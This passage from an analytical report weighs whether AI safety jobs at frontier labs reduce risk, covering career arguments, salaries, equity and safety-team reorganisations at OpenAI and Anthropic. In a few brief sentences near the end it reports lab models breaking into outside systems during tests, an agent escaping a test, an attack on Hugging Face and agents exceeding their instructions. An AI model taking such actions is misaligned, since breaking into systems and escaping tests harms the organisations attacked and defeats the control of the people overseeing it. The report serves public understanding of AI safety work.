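| The same reassuring team with one more good researcher | 20% | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| A team that publishes dangers but fixes none | 50% | 10% | 5.0% |

A team that cuts the danger from 10% to 8% does net harm only if it also lowers the chance of regulators stepping in from 40% to below 25%, which would be a large political effect for a safety team. Net harm is more plausible if the research achieves little, so Remmelt's argument depends heavily on his claim about scaling.

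Cotton-Barratt doubted that investors and regulators can tell a strong safety team from a weak one. If they can't, an extra researcher makes the system safer without making the lab look safer. In the table, the extra researcher lowers the risk from 6.4% to 6.0%, so joining the team could be right even if the lab should never have created it. Remmelt called the point about investors and regulators fair and said he would think about it. Cotton-Barratt also suggested that staff who monitor dangerous abilities could make a lab look less safe, as in the last row. Remmelt was sceptical, because a lab can advertise such a team as proof of how powerful its systems are.

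Replaceability makes the argument harder to use as career advice. If one candidate refuses a safety job, the lab will probably hire someone else, perhaps someone less able or less worried about catastrophe, and keep its reputation. When Derek Shiller asked Remmelt whether he wanted that, Remmelt answered that he would rather the labs leave near-ceremonial safety jobs empty and admit that they are scaling recklessly, but he didn't expect them to. His argument therefore works better as advice to a whole field, or to a job board that sends labs many applicants, than to one person with an offer.

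Shiller thought even a ceremonial job at a lab might be worth taking. Capability researchers may take the risks more seriously if they regularly eat lunch with someone who is worried, and an employee who sees reckless behaviour can blow the whistle. Remmelt said his view depended on whistleblowing, and that if employees actually exposed malpractice, safety staff at labs might do more good than harm. But whistleblowers may get only one chance, and junior staff may never see the most important evidence.

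### How the career advice changed

Remmelt's complaint was partly about 80,000 Hours, whose job board listed lab posts such as IT support and prompt engineering. Benjamin Hilton replied for the charity that working at a lab can be the best career step for some people, even in a non-safety role. After the exchange, the board's staff removed the prompt engineering job. The listings had also accidentally lost their links to the charity's review of lab careers, and the staff restored them.

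80,000 Hours has become more cautious in its advice about lab jobs. In June 2023, it wrote that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety", and that many jobs advancing AI capabilities would not be harmful, especially junior ones. In its 2024 update, it described specific concerns about OpenAI and told readers to avoid most lab jobs unless they had great trust in the company's leaders. By November 2026, its job board listed only safety, policy and security jobs at the three labs.

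80,000 Hours still thinks some lab safety jobs are among the most valuable anywhere, and that a safety researcher can reduce risk by working at a company even if that company is making the world more dangerous overall. It discloses a possible conflict of interest, because Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

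### Solving the problems that hold up a release

Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably wouldn't release a system until it was solved. They may well release a system with an illegible problem, because they don't see it. Solving legible problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

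Suppose a lab won't release a system until it has fixed a visible fault, which would take three years. A few researchers are also working on a hidden fault, which would take four years to fix. If new recruits help to fix the visible fault in two years, the lab releases the system with the hidden fault half fixed instead of three-quarters fixed. The recruits would have done better to explain the hidden fault to the lab's leaders, who would then have waited until it was fixed. Dai considers making a hidden problem visible almost as good as solving it.

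Dai made this argument after wondering why he felt bad that Carlsmith was joining Anthropic. But the argument is no reason to avoid labs, since a university group that solves a visible problem can speed up a release just as much. A reader replied to *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* by suggesting thinking about hidden problems and then joining Anthropic to get its employees to see them. Dai also acknowledged a counterargument that he attributes to Paul Christiano. Work on visible problems, such as making today's models behave, may build the knowledge researchers need for the hidden ones.

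The weakest premise in Dai's argument is that leaders wait for known faults to be fixed before they release a system. The lab in the £200 million example knew about the danger and skipped the tests anyway. If leaders release systems despite known faults, fixing the faults makes the systems safer without bringing their release forward. Dai's argument is therefore weaker the more reckless a lab is. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra supports his premise, because a visible fault did stop a release. Research that prevented the fault might have put a powerful system into use before anyone had found its other faults.

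Safety research could also raise the risk by slowing only the careful labs. Suppose researchers show that every new model needs another three months of tests. If only the careful labs add them, a reckless lab gains customers and investment and may eventually lead the industry. People who made this argument in 2026 wanted more work on rules that bind every lab. The argument holds only if caution costs a lab more than it earns, which may be false when business customers pay for safer products. It also concerns research that uncovers problems, whereas Dai worries about research that removes them.

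### What evidence could settle

According to *When Is AI Safety Research Harmful?*, whether safety research does harm depends on several things, including how hard safety is, how much risk developers will accept and how harmful faster capability research would be. Its example is a house-cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies. Nobody would make money from that robot, so research that stops the killings also makes the robot possible to sell.

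Some of these questions are empirical. Researchers could show legislative staff descriptions of a lab with and without a strong safety team, and ask how much regulation they want in each case. They could also review release decisions to see how often a known fault caused a delay. Nobody appears to have done either, so the claim that safety teams mainly provide reassurance relies on comparisons with industries such as oil and tobacco. Whether safety methods can keep up with scaling is also partly an empirical question, although Remmelt thinks there are fundamental limits. Cotton-Barratt doesn't expect control methods to work on arbitrarily powerful systems, but he thinks they may work for long enough to get AI to do important safety research.

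Other premises depend on whether frontier development should continue. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases soon may welcome an earlier release that Dai would count as a harm. Someone who opposes restrictions on AI won't mind that a safety team makes those restrictions less likely. Even people who want slower progress disagree about its effects. 80,000 Hours notes that if computing power keeps accumulating during a delay, AI could later advance very suddenly, leaving less time to study systems that are nearly dangerous.

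Wanting AI development to stop doesn't by itself imply that working at a lab does harm. Carlsmith supports the right kind of global ban on superintelligence until people understand much better how to build it safely, and he joined Anthropic anyway. To conclude that his job does harm, one would also have to show that it makes such a ban less likely, or brings dangerous systems closer, by enough to outweigh what the work achieves.

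### If the external benefit is negative

In the two-lab example, a subsidy of 0.6 raised the planner's total from 2.0 to 2.5 by moving the researcher from capability research back to safety work at lab A. If that work harmed outsiders by 1.0 instead of benefiting them by 1.0, the same subsidy would reduce the total to 0.5. A lab that ignored its effect on outsiders would then hire too many safety researchers, and a planner would want to tax those jobs or pay people to leave them.

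What she would otherwise do still matters. If the capability job did 3.0 of harm, its total would be −1.0, and moving her to safety work at lab A would improve the total by 1.5, even though both jobs harmed outsiders. Remmelt would presumably want her to leave the lab.

A funder who accepted Remmelt's argument would stop paying for most safety work at labs but could still support outside groups that campaign for restrictions, or lab employees who limit what models are used for. A funder who accepted Dai's argument would choose work by the problem it addresses rather than by who employs the researcher. That funder might pay someone at Anthropic to expose a danger that its leaders had overlooked, but turn down a university group that fixes well-known flaws.

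## How pay, equity and mission move researchers

In the two-lab example, the researcher joined the lab where the sum of her value to the lab and her enjoyment of the job was highest. Californian law makes employers put salary ranges in their job adverts, so we can see part of what real labs would pay. Shares and the appeal of the work are harder to observe, and either may matter more than salary.

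### Advertised salaries

Anthropic advertises lower salaries for safety research than for some of its capability research. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) lists a salary of $350,000 to $500,000. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Code RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026) lists $500,000 to $850,000 for work on improving the company's models at programming. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, RL Engineering* (2025), updated in August 2026, lists the same range. Two other capability jobs start at $350,000, like the alignment job, but go up to $850,000. They are Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Knowledge Foundations* (2026) and a job on the early stages of training, copied in Serendipath's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, Pre-training* (2026).

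OpenAI's safety salaries are similar to Anthropic's at the top but often start lower, as in OpenAI's job listings for *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026), *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026) and *Researcher, Alignment*. An exception is an agent safety job that pays at least $380,000.

In London, Anthropic advertises much higher salaries for safety researchers than the government's UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) lists a salary of £250,000 to £270,000. In 2025, the institute advertised most of its technical research jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, plus a generous pension. The top of that range is 58% of the bottom of Anthropic's.

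| Employer | Work | Place | Posted | Base salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safety: alignment science | San Francisco | March 2026 | $350,000–500,000 |
| Serendipath, for Anthropic | Capability: pre-training | not given | April 2026 | $350,000–850,000 |
| Anthropic | Capability: office work | San Francisco | May 2026 | $350,000–850,000 |
| Anthropic | Capability: coding | San Francisco or New York | June 2026 | $500,000–850,000 |
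| OpenAI | Safety: misalignment | San Francisco | April 2026 | $295,000–445,000 |
| OpenAI | Safety: oversight | San Francisco | May 2026 | $250,000–445,000 |
| OpenAI | Safety: alignment | San Francisco or London | undated | $295,000–500,000 |
| Anthropic | Safety: alignment science | London | February 2026 | £250,000–270,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Safety: technical research | London | 2025 | £65,000–145,000 |

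At the midpoints of the salary ranges, Anthropic's coding job pays $250,000 a year more than its alignment job, or 59%. An alignment researcher who switched might gain less, because the coding team may hire more senior people, and an expert in detecting deception may not be good at speeding up training. The gap may also have changed since March. One job site lists Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), posted on 30 June, with a minimum and maximum salary of $350,000.

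Anthropic's safety researchers are not badly paid by the company's general standards. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company offered experienced software engineers $320,000 to $405,000. The people who train the models are the ones whose pay stands out.

Pay outside the labs and government varies widely. A few non-profit evaluation groups offer salaries that overlap with the low end of the labs' ranges, while many smaller groups depend on one grant after another. American universities often pay new postdoctoral researchers little more than the minimum set by the National Institutes of Health, which was about $62,000 in 2025. None of these employers can offer shares in a fast-growing company.

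### Shares and options

Labs pay researchers partly in *options* and *restricted stock units*. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Anthropic's outstanding options have an average price of $2.89, so when a share is worth $80, the holder can gain about $77 per option. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a free share. Both usually *vest*, meaning the employee earns them by staying at the lab, commonly over four years.

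Suppose a researcher receives 40,000 restricted stock units that vest evenly over four years, and the share price is $80. After two years she owns shares worth $1.6 million before tax, and would lose another $1.6 million if she left. A rival lab can make up for that loss with a large grant of its own shares, but a university can't. This incentive to stay weakens as more shares vest, because after a third year she would lose only $0.8 million. It also weakens if the share price falls.

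On 30 June 2026, Anthropic's outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion more than it would cost to exercise them, according to prospectus figures in International Business Times UK. About half, $50.1 billion, came from options that had already vested. The company also had $23.7 billion of accounting expense for restricted stock still to record, over an average of 2.1 years. The prospectus doesn't break these totals down by team, so they don't show how much a typical safety researcher would lose by leaving.

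A rising share price makes it expensive for rivals to hire people who joined early. In April 2026, Anthropic arranged for selected shareholders, including current and former staff, to sell about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, or $4.66 billion. A researcher who received $1 million of stock at that price would have had about $3.2 million at the closing price on 24 November. A new $1 million grant from a rival would not cover what she stood to lose by leaving.

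Such sales let employees cash in vested shares while a company is still private. Anthropic's staff no longer depend on them, because the company listed on 19 November 2026, as AP reported in *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The shares sold at $83 in the offering, opened at $111.50 and had fallen to $81.91 by the close on 24 November, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026).

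After a listing, a *lock-up* usually stops insiders from selling shares for a time. Anthropic's lasts up to 180 days for most existing holders and up to 365 days for the founders and other large holders, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, and they can sell another 35% after the company publishes results in early 2027. After that, most will have to set the number of shares, price and date of each sale in advance, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Many will then have to wait 60 days before the sale goes through.

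A lock-up ties people to their jobs less than vesting does. Anthropic's rules for staged sales also cover former employees, so a researcher who resigns keeps the shares she has already earned and can sell them later. (People with unexercised options may have less time, since many companies cancel these options some months after an employee leaves.) Vesting doesn't keep everyone, though, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic before his equity vested.

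Wealth from vested equity makes it easier for researchers to leave a lab. Someone with $10 million in the bank can take a job at the AI Security Institute without worrying about the mortgage, or work on a neglected problem without a grant. An extra $200,000 a year also matters less to her, so a pay rise is less likely to keep her. But if she thinks the lab is doing good work, the same money can help her stay, because she can afford to ignore higher offers.

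A researcher with equity can also pay other people to do safety research. NPR reports an estimate that Anthropic's employees hold $232 billion in shares. If they gave 1% of that to safety research, and each researcher cost $500,000 a year, the money would support the 600 technical FTEs in McAleese's count for nearly eight years. Anthropic's job adverts mention matching for employees who donate their shares. The seven founders have each pledged 80% of their stakes to philanthropy, but they can withdraw the pledges, and much of the money could go to causes other than AI safety.

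### Meta's offers and moves between labs

Competition for researchers intensified sharply in 2025. In June, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta was assembling a new team to build superintelligence, and had just agreed to invest about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI and hire its founder, Alexandr Wang. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, replied that only a few people in senior positions had received offers of that size, and that these were not simple signing bonuses. Both men had reasons to slant their accounts, since Altman was trying to keep the staff Bosworth was trying to recruit.

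Most of the people known to have joined the new team had built models, so Meta's offers are better evidence about capability pay than about safety pay. But capability pay affects how much it costs to attract researchers to safety work. If a bidding war raised the capability offer in the worked example from 2.0 to 3.0, the subsidy needed to bring the researcher back to safety would rise from just over 0.5 to just over 1.5.

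Anthropic seems to be better than its rivals at keeping and attracting staff. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through online profiles and other sources, reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80% of its employees through their second year, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favour.

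Ratios like these depend partly on company size. Suppose one lab has 5,000 engineers, another has 1,000, and 2% of each group moves to the other. The larger lab loses 100 people and gains 20, a ratio of five to one, although the two groups are equally willing to move. A company that is hiring quickly also has more jobs to offer.

SignalFire's figures cover employees or engineers as a whole and don't identify safety staff, and a profile seldom shows whether an engineer works on safety. The two-year retention figures only cover people hired by about mid-2023, when Anthropic was small. The figures also predate Meta's largest offers and Anthropic's listing, so they can't show how either affected researchers' choices.

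### Do researchers accept less pay for a mission?

A mission discount is the pay someone gives up to work for an employer whose purpose or culture she prefers. Comparing employers' salaries is a poor way to measure it because the most successful employers can often afford both high pay and good conditions.

*Pay and Beyond* (Castaneda, Bone and Stephany, 2026) studied about ten million American job adverts from 2018 to 2025. Jobs that required AI skills were more likely than similar jobs to advertise remote work, parental leave and an inclusive culture. Before generative AI spread in late 2022, small firms tended to offer benefits in place of some pay, while the largest firms offered high pay and benefits together. The difference has since shrunk, and more firms of every size now combine the two. The study doesn't identify safety researchers or measure what an employer's mission is worth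 to them. But its finding that high pay and benefits can go together shows why a well-paid job at a lab with an attractive mission is no evidence against a mission discount. The lab might have had to pay even more without the mission.

For *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing postdoctoral posts about all their job offers, including those they turned down. He compared offers made to the same person, so that differences in ability wouldn't distort the results. Suppose a very able biologist can earn $110,000 at a firm that lets her publish or $130,000 at one that doesn't, and a less able one can earn $70,000 or $85,000. If the first chooses to publish and the second doesn't, a survey of accepted jobs would show the publishing scientist earning $25,000 more, even though each of them has to give up at least 15% of her pay to publish.

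Stern found that among job offers to the same scientist, those with more scientific freedom paid roughly 25% less. The discount remained when he left out academic jobs, but it disappeared when he no longer compared offers made to the same person. This is good evidence that some scientists accept lower pay for working conditions they value. It is less direct evidence about safety researchers, because freedom to publish also helps a scientist's career, whereas working for a careful lab's mission may not. The sample was also small, and it consisted of biologists in the 1990s, who were not choosing between a cause and several million dollars in shares.

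Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak explain what an employer gains from a shared mission in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005). In their model, a project succeeds with a probability equal to the worker's effort, and more effort costs her more. She works for a bonus, *b*, and for the satisfaction of success, *θ*, which depends on how well the employer's mission fits her own. Her effort is *b* + *θ*. If success is worth 1 to the employer, and the worker's other offers don't push her pay up, the most profitable bonus is

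*b* = (1 − *θ*)/2.

A worker who doesn't care about the mission gets a bonus of 0.5 for each success and succeeds half the time. A worker who does care, with *θ* = 0.4, gets 0.3 and succeeds 70% of the time. The employer gets more successes from the second worker and pays less for each, so people and employers with similar missions have good reason to seek each other out.

By the same arithmetic, if the employer loses her trust and *θ* falls from 0.4 to 0.1, her success rate drops to 40% with the bonus still at 0.3. The employer's best response is to raise the bonus to 0.45, which brings the rate back up to only 55%. So a lab that loses its reputation for safety may have to pay its safety researchers more and still get worse results.

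Trust can also determine whether a lab can hire someone. In the two-lab example, lab A could hire the researcher for less than lab B offered because she liked working there. Her work is worth 1.2 to A, so if she stopped trusting A and *a* fell from 0.3 to zero, A could still afford to pay more than B's 1.0. If she came to dislike working there and *a* fell to −0.3, A would have to pay more than 1.3, so she would go to B. Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic fits this pattern. When he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety there had taken a back seat to products.

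Anthropic's response to Meta's job offers is some of the most direct evidence that researchers at a lab accept lower pay for its mission, but it comes from the company itself. Dario Amodei said in July 2025 that Anthropic would not match individual offers, because it tries to pay people at the same level equally. He added that some of his staff had turned Meta down without talking to Mark Zuckerberg. If they gave up much larger pay packages, they valued something about staying at Anthropic more than the extra money.

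Researchers who turned down large offers to stay at Anthropic may have done so partly for its shares. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and its offer price in November 2026 implied a value of about $1.5 trillion, or 24 times as much. Existing shareholders gained less than that because Anthropic issued new shares in between. Even so, someone who turned down a large offer in mid-2025 and stayed may have ended up richer. Outsiders can't tell whether an employee stayed because they expected this rise or because they cared only about safety, since either motive would have led to the same choice.

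Anthropic's managers apparently can't always tell candidates who care about the mission from those who want the money. Amodei has reportedly worried about whether the company can keep people who are truly committed to its mission now that its shares are worth so much. According to Fore, interviewers have begun asking candidates how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that he had honestly answered that he wouldn't be happy. Candidates may do well on the question mainly by knowing what to say, since some spend more than $4,000 on interview coaching.

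Lower pay would be a more reliable filter for commitment, because uncommitted candidates would be less likely to give up $200,000 a year. But it would also exclude committed people with children or debts, and rivals would outbid Anthropic for others. Judging by advertised salaries, Anthropic doesn't seem to pay less than its main rival, OpenAI. The salary range for its alignment job starts $55,000 above the range for OpenAI's main alignment job and has the same maximum. Anthropic may still pay less than it would have to if safety researchers trusted it less, but the two ranges aren't enough to tell.

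### Location, visas and contracts

A researcher may turn down the best job because it is in the wrong city. Anthropic expects all staff to be in an office at least 25% of the time, and its job posting *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* says it prefers to hire people based in the Bay Area. At the exchange rate of late 2026, its London salaries for the same kind of work were worth about $333,000 to $360,000. Someone who chooses London over San Francisco to live near family may therefore give up more than $100,000 a year. Anyone who knew only the salary could mistake this for a mission discount.

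Immigration rules restrict some researchers to employers that can sponsor them. Anthropic keeps an immigration lawyer and sponsors visas, though it can't do so for every job or candidate. A non-profit group with five staff will usually find sponsorship harder. In September 2025, the American government imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for a year, on many new applications for H-1B visas, which skilled workers commonly use. The fee is small next to a lab's pay packages but could equal a whole salary at a small group. But universities and some non-profit research groups are exempt from the annual limit on these visas, so a foreign researcher may find it easier to enter the country through them. Government jobs that require security clearance can exclude recent immigrants.

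Contracts restrict movement more in London than in San Francisco. Californian courts will not enforce a clause that stops an employee from joining a competitor, so a researcher can leave OpenAI on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday, though she can't take confidential files with her. British courts may enforce such a clause if it protects a legitimate business interest and is no wider than necessary. In April 2025, *Business Insider* reported that DeepMind had held some British staff to clauses lasting up to a year, while continuing to pay them. Notice periods in Britain are also often several months long.

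AI research changes every few months, so a yearlong noncompete clause may keep people at DeepMind even when a rival would pay them more. But these clauses usually cover only competitors, so a safety researcher might have to wait a year to join Anthropic but be able to join the AI Security Institute or a university immediately. This could lead some people to leave the labs, though *Business Insider*'s report doesn't show how many safety researchers the clauses affect.

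### Where trainees go, and whether pay is the cause

Training programmes supply many of the field's new researchers, and their graduates don't all go to the employers that pay most. One of the largest programmes, MATS, pairs people new to AI safety with experienced mentors for several months. In 2025, Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, reported on the careers of about 240 of the people who had finished it before that year, based on their online profiles. About 80% were working on AI safety and 10% on AI capabilities.

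Of those working on safety, 34% were at non-profit groups and 27% at companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Another 18% worked independently, 15% were at universities and 6% worked for governments. Companies employed fewer of these graduates than non-profit groups did, despite paying far more. The graduates might have valued independence, or the labs might have turned many of them down, but the figures don't show who received job offers.

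Labs pay more than non-profit groups, and some researchers move to labs, but labs also have better models and more colleagues. Anthropic kept more of its staff than OpenAI did, but at the time its share price was rising, it had a strong reputation for safety and it was hiring fast. None of the data separate the effect of pay from that of these other attractions. Pay probably has some effect on safety researchers, since it strongly affects other workers. But nobody knows how many of them would move for an extra $100,000 a year, and a funder would need that number to plan a subsidy.

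Researchers could use Stern's method and ask safety staff, in confidence, about every job offer they had received in the past three years, including the salary, shares, location and access to models. Answers from people who turned down their highest-paying offer would show how much pay they gave up and what they got in return. The survey would also need to include people who chose capability research, because a sample of current safety staff would leave out everyone who had left for higher pay.

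Anthropic's listing offers another test, because the prospectus fixed the rules for selling shares in advance. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists up to 1.7 billion shares that become eligible for sale on the second trading day after the company's 2026 results. If unusually many safety researchers leave soon afterwards, but their colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind don't, being able to sell shares would be a likely cause. If they leave when large grants vest instead, unvested shares were probably keeping them there. Either result would show that money affects when people leave, and tracking their next jobs would show whether it also affects where they go.

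## Whether more safety staff change what a lab does

Hiring a safety researcher makes AI safer only if it changes what the lab does. She might develop a method that the lab builds into its models, or persuade managers to be more careful. She might also resign, or threaten to, in the hope that the loss or the publicity makes them reconsider.

### How each kind of influence would show

A method is the easiest contribution to trace, because the lab records when engineers began to use it and how often the model failed before and after. It is harder to know what the engineers would have done without it. Suppose a method cuts the share of tasks in which an agent exceeds its instructions from 8% to 2%, but the product team would have reached 5% on its own. The method then accounts for a drop of three percentage points, not six. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head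 of safety exits*, Johannes Heidecke, who ran safety systems at OpenAI, worked on rule-based rewards, which score a model's answers against written rules during training. Such a method improves the product, so a lab readily adopts it but might also have developed it without a safety team.

Showing that an argument from safety staff changed a decision requires knowing what managers planned before they heard it. A memo from the safety team followed by a postponed release would be good evidence, especially if no accident happened in between. Outsiders rarely see such memos. They see the decision and hear competing accounts of who was responsible for it.

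A resignation has probably had an effect if the lab soon changes what the person objected to and had no other obvious reason to. The change to OpenAI's exit agreements nearly meets this test. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement when he left in 2024, although he risked losing his shares. Journalists then published the terms, and OpenAI dropped them. But this was an easy concession, since it didn't delay any product.

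The worked example of the two labs shows why one researcher's threat to leave rarely wins an expensive concession. Her work is worth $1.2 million a year to lab A, so if the lab pays her $1 million and can't replace her, it loses $0.2 million a year when she leaves. It would accept a delay costing $40 million only if about 200 researchers like her threatened to leave together, or fewer if their departure also made recruiting harder or frightened customers.

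Large groups of employees can succeed by threatening to quit. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned within days. But his return, which those employees wanted, also served their financial interests, because the crisis had put a planned sale of their shares at risk. Researchers who threaten to leave over safety may have to give up unvested shares if they follow through.

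### OpenAI's safety teams

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the team 20% of the computing power that the company had secured by then. That amount would soon be a much smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company acquired more. If the total doubled every year, the share would be 2.5% after three years.

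OpenAI apparently never gave the team even the computing power it had promised, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who spoke to Fortune (2024). They were anonymous, so readers can't check their motives, but Leike made a similar complaint under his own name. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. If these accounts are right, an extra researcher would have achieved less than the team's early plans suggested, because the team had too little computing power to share.

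OpenAI then dissolved the team and said it was integrating the work more closely with its other research. Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024, only about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on AGI safety were still at the company. Kokotajlo, who had left, said the people leaving hadn't coordinated and were "individually giving up". When people resign over several months, managers have time to hire replacements and don't face a single demand.

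Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left that October. According to Fortune (2024), he complained about growing limits on what he could publish. He also thought his warnings would be more persuasive from outside, since people often dismiss warnings from industry as hype. OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team as he left.

OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, which the company disbanded in February 2026, did less safety research than its name suggests. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team had seven employees and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* reports that OpenAI described the team as a support function that explained the company's mission to employees and the public. The company said the team's members had moved to similar work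 elsewhere at OpenAI as part of a routine reorganisation. Even if all seven had left, OpenAI would have lost little safety research, though it might have lost people whose job was to remind colleagues of the mission.

In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Heidecke told staff that he was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026) quotes a memo from Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explaining the change. Chen said that safety work had become harder to coordinate because OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them sooner. He also said that safety staff should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

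That reason is sensible, because a researcher who sees a model only a week before its release can find faults but has little time to fix them, while one who helps plan its training may prevent them. But her manager is now also responsible for getting research done quickly, and may be less willing to take an unwelcome warning to the chief executive. Glaese's background in alignment makes this less of a concern, but a successor might not have that background.

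At the end of July, OpenAI also broke up its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, according to a Financial Times report described in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that specialists in cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times and OpenAI agree that senior staff within existing teams now handle the separate risks. The Next Web points out that a central team's warnings can be filed and forgotten, whereas specialists who sit with the engineers may get faults fixed. But there may then be no single team that sees all the risks together or has clear authority to stop a release.

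To find out whether the safety staff gained or lost influence, someone would have to compare releases before and after the reorganisation and count how often staff found a serious fault and managers waited for them to fix it. OpenAI slowed one model in August and later shelved another, but these decisions don't clearly support Chen, because the attack on Hugging Face had happened in between and would have made managers more cautious however the company was organised.

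### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic is harder to reconcile with the view that more safety staff make a lab more cautious. McAleese counted more technical safety researchers there than at any other frontier lab. But on 24 February, Anthropic (2026) published a version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped its pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's leaders blamed competition. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The policy itself argues more fully that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's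 RSP v3.0*, also consider competition the main justification. They add that the old policy created perverse incentives, plausibly because a lab that must pause once a model is dangerous enough has a reason to conclude that the model is safer than that.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and has worried about AI catastrophe for many years, defended the removal of the pledge, speaking only for himself. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the company's safety staff had argued for the pledge and lost. Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. If people like him helped persuade the company, the safety staff had a lot of influence and used some of it to remove a restriction. Someone who thinks the pledge was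 valuable would then need to worry about what safety researchers believe as well as how many of them a lab employs.

Other employees may have thought the pledge was firmer. In a reply to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic said Anthropic staff had told him more than a dozen times that the pledge bound the company, though he said Karnofsky had always been clear that it didn't. Those staff may have believed for years that they had already won the argument about pausing. A written promise is weak evidence that staff have influence until the company has to give something up to keep it.

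The old policy had effects that outlasted the pledge. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits it with modestly stronger safeguards at Anthropic and with getting OpenAI and DeepMind to write their own frameworks. California and New York then put the idea into law. The staff who wrote the policy may therefore have had a more lasting effect on other labs than on their own. This also makes the resignations at OpenAI harder to interpret, because the people who left in 2020 and 2021 to found Anthropic probably influenced OpenAI's safety policy from outside.

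### What staff caused and what incidents caused

Six months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic became more cautious. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work after its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. It also said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

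The reassignment involved 150 people, nearly four times the 40 technical safety researchers McAleese had counted at Anthropic a year earlier. Most of the 150 probably weren't doing safety research, since reliability includes keeping the service running and privacy mainly protects customers. Still, the company found them within weeks, without waiting for a training programme. That suggests managers' priorities had limited this kind of work more than a shortage of engineers had.

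Anthropic had many safety researchers both when it dropped its pledge in February and when it moved the engineers, so their number can't explain the change of direction, though competition and the incidents can. Safety staff may still have shaped the response to the incidents, because a manager who learns that an agent escaped from a test needs someone who knows how it happened and how to prevent another escape.

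Suppose a lab has a 10% chance this year of fixing weak security around its agents. More safety staff would raise the chance to 20%, an attack would raise it to 50%, and both together would raise it to 90%. The extra staff add 10 percentage points without an attack and 40 after one, so their share of the total 80-point rise depends on whether we count their effect before or after that of the attack. If the lab fixed its security soon after an attack, someone who looked only at the timing would give the attack all the credit.

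If this is roughly right, safety researchers matter most when they have a remedy ready before anything goes wrong. Their work may look useless for years because managers keep rejecting it. For example, a team might design a better way to isolate agents in 2025, see managers reject it as too slow, and then see the lab install it within a week in 2026.

OpenAI's response to its incidents fits this pattern but doesn't prove it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the company announced new security protocols along with the pause. OpenAI then slowed work on a model whose hacking ability might have reached "critical", a threshold that safety staff had written into company policy years before. Managers might still have acted without that threshold, since they had just seen what their agents could do to Hugging Face.

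### The resignations of 2026

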